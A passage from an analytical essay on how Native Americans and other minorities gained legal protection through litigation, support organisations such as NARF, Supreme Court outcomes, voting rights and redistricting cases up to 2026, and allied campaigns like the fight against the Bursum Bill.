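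The new commission could hear claims from any tribe, on much broader grounds. The *Index to the Indian Claims Commission Decisions* lists among these grounds "unconscionable consideration", meaning a shockingly low price for land, and breaches of fair dealing that no existing law covered. Tribes had five years to file. They brought roughly 370 petitions, which the commission divided into 617 cases. They filed nearly twice as many claims in those five years as in the previous sixty-five. By the time the commission closed in 1978, it had decided more than 500 of the cases and awarded about $818 million. Most of the losses were old, so the rush of claims after 1946 shows how many the earlier procedure had kept out. The commission could award money but could not return land.

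### Section 141 in Canada

Canada instead restricted the money for claims in 1927, when Parliament added section 141 to the Indian Act, the main statute governing Native people there. The section made it a crime to ask for or accept money from a Native person to pursue a band's claim without the written consent of the minister in charge of Indian affairs. The penalty was a fine of $50 to $200 or up to two months in jail. A lawyer paid from a collection among band members could be prosecuted, and few bands had any other way to pay one. People often describe section 141 as a ban on hiring lawyers, but the text does not go that far.

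Parliament passed the section just after rejecting a land claim by the Allied Tribes of British Columbia, which had been raising money to take its case to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal. The organization collapsed soon afterward. Bands brought hardly any land claims over the next two decades, though the Depression and the Second World War would have made fundraising difficult even without the section.

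Parliament dropped section 141 in 1951. The Nisga'a of northwestern British Columbia, who had petitioned the Privy Council in 1913, did not sue the province until 1967. They lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1973, in *Calder v. British Columbia*, partly because they had not obtained the province's permission to sue it. But six of the seven judges accepted that Canadian law recognized Aboriginal title to land, and the federal government agreed that year to begin negotiating claims. The sixteen-year gap suggests that ending the restriction mattered less than finding money and a willing lawyer, as Epp's theory predicts.

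### The Native American Rights Fund

In the United States the money came first from the federal government, which funded legal services programmes for the poor in the mid-1960s as part of the war on poverty. Many of these programmes were on or near reservations. According to the Native American Rights Fund's account of its origins, lawyers in these programmes found that their Native clients' problems often involved treaties, trust land and a specialized body of federal law that few people knew. They also saw that one poor client's case could settle a question for the whole country but might fail just because the money ran out.

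One of the programmes, California Indian Legal Services, started a national project in 1970 with money from the Ford Foundation. The project became the Native American Rights Fund (NARF), which separated from its parent in 1971 and moved to Boulder, Colorado. The Carnegie Corporation paid to start its law library. NARF began with three lawyers and within a few years had fifteen, in a full-time staff of forty. It now has more than twenty lawyers, who handle over sixty major cases at a time. Its board has thirteen members, all Native people from different tribes.

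Very few Native people were lawyers when NARF began. Estimates for the late 1960s are a few dozen at most. By 2015 there were more than 2,500, according to Native American Bar Association figures reported by the Native news outlet ICT (2015).

NARF chooses cases for their breadth and the precedents they might set, which is very close to what Galanter meant by playing for rules. Its lawyers helped the Menominee tribe of Wisconsin regain federal recognition in 1973 and helped tribes in Washington State establish their treaty fishing rights. Collins writes in *Native American Rights Fund* that NARF has taken part in nearly every Indian law case in the Supreme Court since its founding. Outside funding probably also reduced the Secretary of the Interior's control, because the 1871 statute covered agreements to pay for legal work and NARF could represent a tribe without charge.

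Lawyers and allies are hard to treat as separate causes when assessing the membership thesis, because Congress and a wealthy foundation paid for the lawyers. Without those allies, tribes would have had to pay for long-term legal representation themselves, and few could afford it in 1970.

### Wins and losses in the Supreme Court

The tribes did well in the Supreme Court at first. David Getches, one of NARF's earliest lawyers and later a law professor, counted the results up to 2000. *Hope for Indian Tribes in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Berger 2017) summarizes his figures and extends the count to 2015. *Supreme Court Outcomes*, on the blog Turtle Talk, gives a separate count going back to 1959 by Matthew Fletcher, a law professor who writes there. The most recent figures are in the *25th Anniversary Report* (2026) of the Tribal Supreme Court Project, which coordinates the tribes' advocacy before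 the Court.

| Period | Share of cases tribal interests won | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1987 | 60% (49 of 82) | Fletcher |
| 1969–1986 | 58% | Getches |
| 1986–2000 | 23% | Getches |
| 1990–2015 | 23.5% (11.5 of 49) | Berger |
| Terms beginning 2015–2024 | 70% (14 of 20) | Tribal Supreme Court Project |

The counts cover overlapping periods and use different rules; Berger, for example, scores a split result as half a win. But all the counts that cover the late 1980s show that tribes began losing much more often. Getches found that even convicted criminals did better, winning 36 per cent of the time.

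A low win rate does not by itself prove that the Court was hostile. The party that asks the Supreme Court to review a case wins about two-thirds of the time, by the figures Galanter cites, so a tribe that was always defending a lower-court victory could expect to win only about a third of its cases. The tribes did worse than that, and the Court also rarely agreed to hear their appeals. Fletcher's study of petitions for review filed between 1987 and 1993, as Berger recounts it, found that the Court accepted 1 of 93 from tribal interests but 14 of 37 from state and local governments opposing them. The justices' clerks tended to describe a tribe's petition as important only to the parties, while treating similar petitions against tribes as nationally important.

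Two more defeats in 2001, both limiting tribes' power over non-members on reservations, led more than 200 tribal leaders, lawyers and others to meet in Washington on the morning of September 11. Many stayed on after the attacks. Riyaz Kanji, a former Supreme Court clerk, suggested that the tribes set up a joint centre to improve their work before the Court, as the states had done in the 1990s. NARF and the National Congress of American Indians, the main national association of tribes, then founded the Tribal Supreme Court Project.

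The Project now has a network of more than 300 volunteer lawyers and academics and has followed about 550 cases. It finds experienced Supreme Court lawyers for tribes, runs practice hearings and coordinates amicus briefs, which are arguments from people or groups who are not parties to the case. Briefs supporting tribes had often repeated one another, and the Project tries to make each one add something. It has also recruited states to file in support of tribes. In its early years it worked mostly to keep cases away from the Court.

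### Lawyers or judges

Tribes won half their cases in the first four terms of the Tribal Supreme Court Project, but none in the terms from 2005 to 2010, after John Roberts became Chief Justice. In its ten-year report, the Project put the overall win rate at about 25 per cent, no better than before, and Berger wrote in 2017 that the Project had "not obviously improved success rates".

The later record of 14 wins in 20 cases somewhat overstates the tribes' success. It includes a 2014 decision from before the period began and a four-four tie that only left a tribe's earlier victory in place. Without the 2014 decision, and with the tie scored as a loss, as Fletcher scored ties, the tribes won 12 of 19, which is still a remarkable recovery. The Project claims some of the credit but acknowledges that the change in justices may also explain it.

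In 2017 Neil Gorsuch, who knows federal Indian law unusually well, replaced Antonin Scalia, who had rarely favoured tribal authority over outsiders. Tribes won 10 of the next 14 cases in which Gorsuch took part, and he voted for them in nine of those wins. Two Oklahoma cases show how much a single seat can matter. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court held by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was in the majority, died that September, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court ruled five to four that states could prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. The cases raised different legal questions, but the eight justices who sat in both divided the same way, so Barrett's vote decided the second.

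Another way to separate the two causes is to compare cases in which the same lawyers argue for and against tribes. The Solicitor General's office, whose lawyers are among the most skilled and experienced at the Supreme Court, does both. Turtle Talk's *Tenth Justice Lost in Indian Country* (2018), a set of slides on preliminary research, reports that the office tends to win when it opposes tribes and that its success rate drops sharply when it supports them. Skill can hardly explain that difference, but the strength of the cases might explain part of it. Fletcher (2011), in *The Tenth Justice Lost in Indian Country*, notes that the office often opposes tribes in disputes over federal statutes, where its legal position is stronger. It usually supports them in cases about judge-made law.

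Tribes also did better in the federal appeals courts, with many of the same lawyers. Turtle Talk's *Tribal Interests Win-Loss Rates in the 21st Century* reports that they won 56.6 per cent of 412 appeals between 2000 and 2009, but only 41.7 per cent of 132 in the early 2010s.

The judges' views therefore seem to explain most of the swings. But those views don't follow party lines very closely, and lawyers can sometimes change them. Berger notes that liberal justices such as Ginsburg and David Souter often voted against tribes. She thinks they found tribal governments unfamiliar and possibly unfair, since the Constitution does not bind tribes and most tribes base citizenship on descent. In *United States v. Lara* (2004), the Project's allies tried to present tribes as governments. The question was whether Congress could recognize a tribe's power to prosecute Native people from other tribes.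 The Court in *Kagama* had relied on the tribes' weakness, but the National Congress of American Indians argued in its brief that Congress could act because tribes were sovereign. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, and Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned similarly in the majority opinion.

Lawyers also account for the number of cases. The Supreme Court decided about 60 cases on tribal rights before 1960 and more than twice as many afterwards. This fits Epp's theory well, although the support structure he describes could get the tribes a hearing far more reliably than it could win them a majority.

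### The cost of relying on outsiders

Some Native critics think this approach makes tribes ask for too little. Jaimes (2023), in *Native American Rights Fund*, reports the complaint that NARF has never challenged the American legal framework by demanding complete internal sovereignty for a client, and seeks negotiation and settlement instead. Federal courts can award only what federal law allows. The Sioux won more than $100 million for the Black Hills in 1980 and have refused to take it because they want the land.

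Coordination can also harm individual tribes. The Project sometimes tried to keep a case out of the Supreme Court even when the tribe had lost in the court below. This makes sense for tribes as a whole, because a defeat there would bind all of them, but the tribe in that case has to live with its loss for everyone else's benefit. A company that gives up one case to get a better rule later makes that sacrifice for its own benefit.

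John Echohawk, NARF's longtime director, defended its selectiveness in an interview with ICT. He said NARF had to choose issues that mattered most to Native people and that "we think we can do something about". When it began, he said, termination was "alive and well" and tribal sovereignty was a new idea. Since then, he said, the government had largely reversed the policy and come to recognize tribal sovereignty. His account suggests that the lawyers won something important. Such victories do not help a tribe that rejects American authority altogether, because an American court is unlikely to rule that it has no authority over the tribe.

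Jaimes also reports the complaint that an organization that relies on federal money cannot be a truly effective advocate against the government. Federal money can indeed limit advocacy. In 1996 Congress barred groups that accept federal legal services money from bringing class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many people at once. But that same year, NARF lawyers helped bring one of the largest class actions ever filed against the government, over the Interior Department's mismanagement of money it held for Native landowners. The government agreed in 2009 to settle it for $3.4 billion. Some tribes can now pay for this work themselves. Native News Online's *Supreme Court Sovereignty Project Gets $600K Boost* reports that the San Manuel Band of Mission Indians in California has given the Tribal Supreme Court Project $600,000 over two years.

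## Votes and what they changed

Lawyers can get a group a hearing, but a judge still decides the case. Votes ought to protect a group earlier, because a politician who needs its support has a reason to consider its interests before any law passes. Many Native Americans lacked this influence for decades after the Indian Citizenship Act of 1924, because several states still kept them from voting on grounds other than race.

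### Citizens who could not vote

Arizona's constitution denied the vote to anyone "under guardianship", a phrase that normally refers to people whom a court has found unable to manage their own affairs. In *Porter v. Hall* (1928), the Arizona Supreme Court applied the phrase to Native people on reservations because the federal government treated them as wards.

In 1947 Frank Harrison, a veteran of the Second World War, and Harry Austin, chairman of the Fort McDowell Yavapai, tried to register to vote in Maricopa County. The county recorder, Roger Laveen, turned them away. In *Harrison v. Laveen* (1948), the court unanimously overruled its twenty-year-old decision in *Porter*. It held that "guardianship" in the constitution meant only a guardianship that a court sets up for a particular person, not the federal government's relation to Native people as a class.

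New Mexico's constitution barred "Indians not taxed" from voting. Miguel Trujillo, a teacher from Isleta Pueblo and a former Marine, tried to register in 1948 and sued when the registrar refused. Three federal judges ruled for him in *Trujillo v. Garley*, less than three weeks after *Harrison*. Native people in New Mexico paid most state taxes, though not property tax on reservation land. A white citizen who had paid no tax could still vote, so the judges concluded that the rule discriminated by race.

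Utah denied the vote to Native people living on reservations by treating them as non-residents of the state. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the law in 1956, partly on the grounds that Native voters might gain control of county spending while paying little of the tax that supported it. The legislature repealed the law in 1957, after the U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal. In North Dakota, the state constitution required Native voters to have cut their ties with their tribe until 1958. The Native American Rights Fund writes that state law made it impossible for Native people to vote until that year, which is a little too strong, because the state's highest court had let some residents of the Standing Rock reservation vote in 1920.

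Less direct barriers lasted longer. Arizona kept its English literacy test until Congress suspended such tests nationwide in 1970. By one estimate, 80 to 90 per cent of the state's Native people were illiterate in 1948. Officials also drew districts with unequal populations. In Apache County, Arizona, where most residents were Navajo, one county board district had about 26,700 people, while the other two had fewer than 6,000 combined. When Navajo voters sued in the 1970s, the county argued that the 1924 act was unconstitutional and that the Navajo were not citizens. A federal court rejected the argument and ordered new districts.

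The federal government, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Congress of American Indians all filed briefs supporting Harrison in the 1948 case. According to a 1947 federal report, most states had already dropped their voting restrictions, but Arizona and New Mexico had not. Denying the vote to men who had just served in the war was also hard to defend. In these two states, Native Americans therefore had citizenship, lawyers and allies before they had the vote, and public opinion had probably shifted too. The vote did not bring quick protection, and Congress adopted its policy of termination five years later, in 1953.

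### Close elections

Native voters can decide a close election in a state where they are numerous. In 2002 Senator Tim Johnson of South Dakota, a Democrat, beat John Thune by 524 votes out of about 337,000. Johnson won more than 90 per cent of the vote in Shannon County, on the Pine Ridge reservation, and his lead there was about five times his statewide margin. It is fair to call those votes decisive, though in a race this close the same is true of many other groups of a few hundred people.

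Heidi Heitkamp, also a Democrat, won a Senate seat in North Dakota in 2012 by 2,936 votes, with large leads in the counties with large reservation populations. She later sponsored Savanna's Act, a bill to improve the federal response to the disappearance and murder of Native people. Her career shows how narrow this kind of influence is, because Native voters again turned out for her in large numbers in 2018 but could not prevent her from losing by about eleven points. Congress passed Savanna's Act in 2020 under other sponsors.

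In 2013, a few months after Heitkamp took office, North Dakota's legislature tightened the state's voter identification rules. Many people on reservations had no street address to show on an identity card, and two tribes took part in lawsuits against the rules. In a 2020 settlement, the state agreed to accept identification issued by tribal governments. A losing party has an obvious reason to make voting harder for a group whose votes have just decided an election. The timing does not prove that this was the motive, and supporters of the law said it was meant to prevent fraud.

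### What the Voting Rights Act changed

Better measurements come from the American South, where Black citizens gained the vote, lost it and gained it again. Black men voted in large numbers after 1867. Between 1870 and 1910 southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race but kept most Black adults from registering until the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Suresh Naidu (2012) estimated the effects of these rules by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Where a state took the vote away, the number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10 to 23 per cent, with no clear change in white schools.

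Congress restored the vote with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The act's strictest rules applied to places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where turnout in the 1964 presidential election was below 50 per cent. These were six southern states and part of North Carolina. They had to stop using literacy tests, and the federal government could send examiners there. Under Section 5, they also needed federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any election rule. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 per cent of those eligible to about 60 per cent in two years.

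In *Valuing the Vote*, Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) examined whether politicians treated Black communities differently after 1965, using the money that southern states passed on to their counties. Because much else was changing at the time, they compared states that had used literacy tests with southern states that had not. For each group, they measured how the gap in turnout and state aid between counties with larger and smaller Black populations changed over time. In the former literacy-test states, both turnout and aid rose more in counties with larger Black populations. The elasticity of aid to turnout was about one, so a county whose turnout rose by 10 per cent could expect roughly 10 per cent more money.

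This is strong evidence that votes attract public money, but it does not show who benefited inside each county, where white officials often still decided how to spend the money. *The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality* (Aneja and Avenancio-Leon, 2019) provides evidence closer to the individual level, using confidential census records on workers. It compares neighbouring counties where only one was under the strict federal rules, and estimates that those rules narrowed the wage gap between Black and white workers by about 5.5 percentage points between 1950 and 1980.

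Government jobs explain part of the change. In covered counties, Black workers became 2 to 4 per cent more likely than white workers to get one, and these jobs paid Black workers about 20 per cent more than private ones. Private firms that competed with the government for Black workers had to raise wages too. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 also opened jobs to Black workers, but it applied everywhere, so it should have affected both counties in a pair. Aneja and Avenancio-Leon think the vote worked mainly by changing what all politicians had to do to win, as Madison would have expected, and less by putting Black candidates in office.

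Most of these findings concern money and jobs, which are not legal protection in the strict sense. Spending is a reasonable substitute, because it is very hard to observe the losses that legislators would have inflicted if they had not feared the voters. But spending does not show whether a minority that can vote is safe when the majority badly wants something the minority has.

From 1976, foreign residents who had lived in Sweden for three years could vote in local elections without becoming citizens. Kåre Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, compared municipalities where noncitizens made up different shares of the new electorate. Where their share was sizeable, spending on education and on social and family services rose substantially. Municipalities with many immigrants also differed from others in other ways, so the comparison is less clean than one between neighbouring counties.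 Still, it suggests that the vote itself can change policy, even for people whose legal status has not otherwise improved.

### How white southerners responded

*Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2023) uses county records of registration by race for ten southern states. It finds that the Voting Rights Act also raised white registration, as white southerners responded to the new Black electorate. With an extra ten percentage points in a county's Black population share, the racial gap in registration narrowed by an estimated 0.3 points more in covered counties than in others. Without the white response, it would have narrowed by 3.6 points more.

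The rise in white registration was concentrated in counties that elected their commissioners from separate districts, where Black candidates had the best chance of winning. White registration jumped after a county elected its first Black official and kept climbing for at least ten years. Bernini and colleagues ruled out the explanation that ending literacy tests had merely let more white people who could not read register. Black southerners were still far better off than when hardly any of them could vote, but a group gains less from its new votes if its opponents also turn out in greater numbers.

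White officials may have responded to Black enfranchisement by sending more Black people to prison. In *Enfranchisement and Incarceration after the 1965 Voting Rights Act*, the political scientists Nicholas Eubank and Adriane Fresh compared prison admissions by race from about 1940 to 1985. Black admissions rose more in states under the act's Section 5 than in other states, and the rise was larger where Black voters posed a greater electoral threat. They conclude that white officials turned to imprisonment after losing another means of control.

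By contrast, Giovanni Facchini, Brian Knight and Cecilia Testa found that Black arrest rates fell in covered counties with many new Black voters. The fall was in arrests by sheriffs, who are elected. Arrests by city police, many of whose chiefs were appointed, showed no such change overall. This result and Eubank and Fresh's can both be true, because sheriffs in counties with many Black voters needed their support, but prison admissions also depended on state legislators, prosecutors and judges, many of whom answered to white majorities. Eubank and Fresh's comparison between states is also more likely to be distorted by other differences, such as trends in crime, than a comparison between neighbouring counties would be. Neither result captures the whole effect of the vote on criminal justice.

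That white southerners responded to votes suggests that votes were of some use. The combined evidence supports the view that votes bring real gains, at least from officials who need them, but it gives much less support to the idea that voting protects a minority from officials who don't need its votes.

### Do courts protect the powerless?

In American constitutional law, the argument that courts should protect groups that cannot protect themselves by voting comes from a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone upheld a ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable oil, writing that courts should generally defer to legislatures on economic matters. In footnote four, he suggested that judges might look harder at laws that obstruct the political process or are aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice might keep such groups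 from finding the partners they need to win in ordinary politics. The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed this idea into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), arguing that judges should mainly make sure the political process is open to everyone.

Regular protection of this kind would count against the membership thesis, but the record before 1938 contains little of it. In 1903, the year of *Lone Wolf*, Jackson Giles asked the Supreme Court to order Alabama officials to register him and thousands of other Black citizens to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused. He reasoned that putting names on a list would achieve nothing if white Alabamians were determined to keep Black people from voting. He said relief had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington, but Giles had gone to court because he had no influence over either.

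The legal historian Michael Klarman argues in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004) that this is the usual pattern, because judges belong to the same society as everyone else and seldom get far ahead of public opinion. The Court ended legal segregation in schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), when about half the country already agreed, Black voters in northern cities had become important to both parties, and segregation was embarrassing the government abroad. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Large-scale change came after Congress and the executive branch took up the cause.

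Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional scholar, describes a similar problem in *The Paradox of Political Power* (2012). Judges deciding whether to give a group special protection ask whether it is politically powerless, but a group usually needs considerable power before they will agree that it is. In 1971, for example, half a century after women won the vote nationally, the Supreme Court began striking down laws that discriminated against them. When four justices argued in 1973 for treating such laws as strictly as laws that discriminated by race, they cited Congress's recent action against sex discrimination.

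The 1948 voting cases fit Klarman's account well. Most states already let Native people vote, and the courts in Arizona and New Mexico extended the vote in two that did not. But courts can do more than ratify what has already happened. In *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down the rule that kept Black Texans out of the Democratic primary, the only election that mattered in most of the South. About 3 per cent of Black adults in the South were registered to vote in 1940 and about 20 per cent in 1952, and Klarman himself gives the ruling much of the credit for the increase. Black southerners had very little power in 1944, though they had skilled lawyers and allies in the North.

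Another objection concerns which groups need help. In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), Bruce Ackerman pointed out that a discrete and insular group is often easier to organize than one whose members are scattered or can hide who they are, because its members know one another and can punish a leader who betrays them. A tribe on a reservation has some of these advantages, which helps explain how a few thousand votes in one county could matter so much in 2002.

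Footnote four has done little to protect Native Americans against Congress, though they look like an obvious case for it. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a federal hiring preference for tribal members because their status was political, not racial. That reasoning protects many laws that benefit tribes, but it also means judges usually apply a lenient test when Congress singles tribes out, whether to help or to harm them.

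### *Louisiana v. Callais*

A vote can lose most of its value even when no one is turned away from the polls. Mapmakers can "crack" a group by splitting it among several districts where it is always outnumbered, or "pack" it into one district that it wins by a needlessly large margin. Either way, the group elects fewer candidates. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act has been the main law used to challenge such maps. In 1980 the Supreme Court read it as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Two years later Congress amended it to cover any voting practice that "results in" the denial or abridgement of the right to vote on account of race.

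Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), voters challenging a map first had to show that their minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that the majority group voted as a bloc that usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates. A court then considered all the circumstances. The challengers did not have to prove what the legislators had intended.

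On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court changed this test in *Louisiana v. Callais*. After a lower court found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated Section 2, the state drew a second majority-Black district. Other voters then challenged the new map as racial discrimination. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, struck it down. He cited social change in the South, the close link between race and party, and the risk that litigants would present partisan complaints as racial ones in court (Bomboy 2026, *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*).

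Section 2 now applies only when the evidence supports a strong inference that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must offer alternative maps that are drawn without using race and meet the state's legitimate aims as well as the adopted map does. They must also show that party differences alone do not explain racial differences in voting. Evidence of discrimination from long ago counts for much less than before. The Court left challengers one way to win without proving that a particular legislator meant to discriminate. If the state's own criteria usually produce maps with more districts where minorities are the majority than the adopted map has, a judge may infer that race explains the state's choice.

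The requirement about party is probably the hardest to meet in the South, where most Black voters are Democrats. Since 2019 federal courts have refused to hear complaints that a map is unfair to a party, so a state whose map weakens Black voters can defend it by saying it was aimed at Democrats. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the decision made Section 2 "all but a dead letter". The majority answered that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so unequal results alone are not enough for Congress to use its power to enforce the amendment.

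The Native American Rights Fund (2026) responded that it had never lost a redistricting case on the merits. It said that it and its partners had won cases in Montana, South Dakota, Nebraska and North Dakota in the previous five years. That record is now less useful for predicting future cases because the rules have changed.

### Turtle Mountain and Spirit Lake

The North Dakota case shows what the change means for Native voters. The Turtle Mountain and Spirit Lake reservations lie about 55 miles apart in the north of the state. After the 2020 census, the legislature split the Turtle Mountain area between two House districts, in which Native people made up about 80 per cent and 32 per cent of the voting-age population. It put Spirit Lake in a third district, where Native people made up 23 per cent. The tribes asked for one district containing both reservations, and when the legislature refused,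 they sued in February 2022.

According to *Supreme Court orders another look at Native voting rights case* (2026), a report by the news site Indianz.Com, Native voters in the region had usually elected two representatives and a senator of their choice, but under the 2021 map they elected one representative and no senator. Judge Peter Welte ruled for the tribes in November 2023 after a four-day trial, and in January 2024 he ordered the state to use the district they had proposed. In November 2024, the district's voters elected three tribal members to the legislature, including Collette Brown, one of the plaintiffs.

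The same communities went from three legislators to one and back to three, while their right to vote stayed the same. Candidates and turnout also varied, but most of the difference probably came from where the district lines ran. The gain was modest, since three members make up about 2 per cent of the state's legislature.

North Dakota appealed, arguing that only the federal government could sue under Section 2. In May 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven states including the Dakotas, agreed. Russano (2025) notes in *Turtle Mountain v. Howe* that no other federal appeals court has taken this view. According to Russano, the ruling mattered greatly to Native voters because the Justice Department had brought only one Section 2 suit on their behalf in the previous twenty years, while private suits had won them fairer districts and better access to early voting. If the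 ruling had stood, Native voters would have had to rely on the federal government to enforce their rights under Section 2.

The Supreme Court put the Eighth Circuit's ruling on hold in July 2025. On 18 May 2026 it set the ruling aside and told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Callais*, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians, et al., Petitioners v. Michael Howe* (2025). Jackson dissented, pointing out that the only issue was whether private parties could sue, which *Callais* had not addressed. She would have reversed the Eighth Circuit outright.

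The tribes' lawyers welcomed the order, but the tribes soon lost their trial victory because of it. On 7 July the Eighth Circuit's *Judgment* (2026) threw out Welte's 2023 decision because he had applied what was now the wrong test. It did not reconsider whether private parties can sue.

The state then asked Welte to end the case and withdraw the district he had ordered. The North Dakota Secretary of State's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Secretary Howe's Motion for Judgment* (2026) repeats the argument against private suits and calls the joint district "dumbbell-shaped". It also relies on Welte's findings that the legislature sought the tribes' views and believed its map was lawful, and that the map followed traditional criteria better than the tribes' proposals did. Those findings did not defeat the tribes' claim under the old test, but they could under *Callais*.

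On 28 August the tribes asked permission to file an amended complaint that adds claims under the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments. The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians' *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File First Amended Complaint* (2026) closely follows the approach that *Callais* still allows. It alleges that computer-generated maps following the state's own criteria tend to join the two reservations, which makes the state's adopted map a statistical outlier. To separate race from party, it cites local elections without party labels on the ballot. In a 2022 race for county commissioner, a Native candidate won about 80 per cent of the vote in a precinct where nearly all adults were Native, while her white opponent won about 81 per cent in a mostly white precinct.

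That evidence looks well suited to the new test, and partisanship is a weaker defense here than in Louisiana. The tribes allege that the legislature never claimed a partisan aim and that its map slightly increased the number of districts Joe Biden had carried. But these are still allegations, and the state argues that it is too late for the tribes to change their case. Lonna Jackson-Street, who chairs the Spirit Lake Tribe, said, "The Supreme Court changed the rules, but it did not change the facts" (Benallie 2026, *North Dakota tribes will re-argue their voter discrimination case*). The court-ordered district was still in force in August, and Brown was running for re-election there in November.

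*Callais* may also make it riskier for a legislature to help Native voters voluntarily. North Dakota's 2021 map gave the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation a House district of its own, and local Republicans challenged it as racial discrimination. The Supreme Court upheld the district in January 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court upholds a North Dakota state House district*. The lower court had accepted the Voting Rights Act as a good reason for creating the district. In *Callais*, Louisiana offered much the same reason for its second Black-majority district and lost.

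For a small minority, votes only partly achieve their intended purpose of ending reliance on other people's goodwill, because the majority's representatives draw the districts and the minority needs a court to undo a bad map. It still depends on having lawyers, a rule that lets it sue, and judges who read the law its way. The tribes in North Dakota had lawyers and won at trial, but lost the judgment because of a Louisiana case in which they had no part.

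In 1982, Congress overturned the Supreme Court's narrow reading of Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, with the Senate voting 85 to 8. Congress could still settle the dispute over private suits by adding a sentence to the act. Restoring the old test for unfair maps would be much harder, because the Court now bases the intent requirement partly on the limits of the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress cannot change by ordinary legislation.

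## Outsiders protected by allies or by rights owed to any person

Many groups have had neither citizenship nor a vote in the state that decided their fate, but some won protection anyway. A few had allies among the voters, as the membership thesis would predict. Others won because a court applied a rule that covered any person, and those cases are harder to explain with the thesis.

### Two campaigns over Native land

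In December 1829 President Jackson asked Congress for the means to move the eastern tribes across the Mississippi. Opponents responded with the largest petition campaign the country had seen. Jeremiah Evarts, a lawyer who worked for a missionary board, wrote essays on the tribes' treaty rights, and more than a hundred newspapers reprinted them. The educator Catharine Beecher secretly organized the first national petition drive by women. In Pittsburgh 670 women signed a single petition.

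Jackson's supporters held almost 64 per cent of the seats in the House, but the Indian removal bill nearly failed there, as Jenkins and Gray (2023) recount in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*. Joseph Hemphill, a Jacksonian from Pennsylvania, wanted to send neutral commissioners to ask the tribes whether they were willing to move, which would have delayed removal by up to a year. The Speaker, Andrew Stevenson, broke three tied procedural votes in the bill's favour. It passed on 26 May 1830 by 102 votes to 97.

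Nearly all the petitions came from free states. Representatives who presented more of them were less likely to vote for removal, but that relationship disappeared when Jenkins and Gray accounted for party, slavery and the district's support for Jackson. The petitioners seem mostly to have reached representatives who would have opposed the bill anyway. But this statistical test could easily miss a few converts, and three more converts would have defeated the bill.

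The slave states also had extra House seats, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the people held in slavery, who could not vote, when it divided seats among the states. This added to the power of the planters who wanted Native land. Southern members voted heavily for removal, and because it passed by five votes, the extra seats were probably decisive.

Supporting the bill lost members a significant share of the vote at the next election in districts where Jackson was not especially popular. Five of the ten House votes that best explained changes in members' support were about removal. But the act was already law, and in September 1830 Jackson's negotiators used bribes to get the Choctaws to sign the first treaty under it.

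The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico faced a smaller threat in the 1920s. They held their land under Spanish grants that the United States had recognized. In 1877 the Supreme Court had ruled that they were not a "tribe" under the law barring tribes from selling land without federal consent, and outsiders acquired many parcels inside the grants. A 1913 decision implied the opposite. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mountain States Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Pueblo of Santa Ana* (1985), this put in doubt the titles of about 3,000 claimants. The claimants and their families numbered about 12,000, more than the Pueblos themselves.

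In May 1921, Senator Holm Bursum of New Mexico introduced the first of several bills on the dispute over Pueblo land (Long, *Senator Bursum and the Pueblo Indian Lands Act of 1924*, 1949). The Bursum Bill would have let outsiders claim this land by proving ten years' residence, according to Horn's *The Cause of Every American Artist*. The Senate passed a version in September 1922 after Bursum assured it that all interested parties were in favour, although no one had asked the Pueblos.

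The Pueblos learned of the bill from John Collier, a community organizer whom the General Federation of Women's Clubs had sent to warn them. *An Unexpected Alliance* (Huebner, 2009) describes how the clubwomen also supported returning land to tribes and Native religious freedom. In November, 121 delegates from twenty Pueblos met at Santo Domingo and denounced the bill. A delegate from Taos moved that the bill's terms be reversed and applied to white voters, to see what would happen. The Senate recalled the bill that month. In January a Pueblo delegation toured Chicago, New York and Washington, while artists and writers from Santa Fe and Taos published articles in the national press. Support for the bill in Congress soon collapsed.

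### Why the second campaign succeeded

The majority had much less at stake in 1922 than it had during removal. Removal opened land for cotton across several states, and the Choctaws alone gave up 11 million acres in 1830. All the Pueblo grants together covered about 340,000 acres. Most of the disputed parcels ranged from a town lot to a few acres, and the Pueblos left about 80 per cent of the claims uncontested. Few people outside New Mexico stood to gain from the Bursum Bill, and some inside the state stood to lose, because the Pueblos attracted tourists. The writer Mary Austin, one of their allies, recommended them to an audience in 1923 as "a form of entertainment, peculiarly our own".

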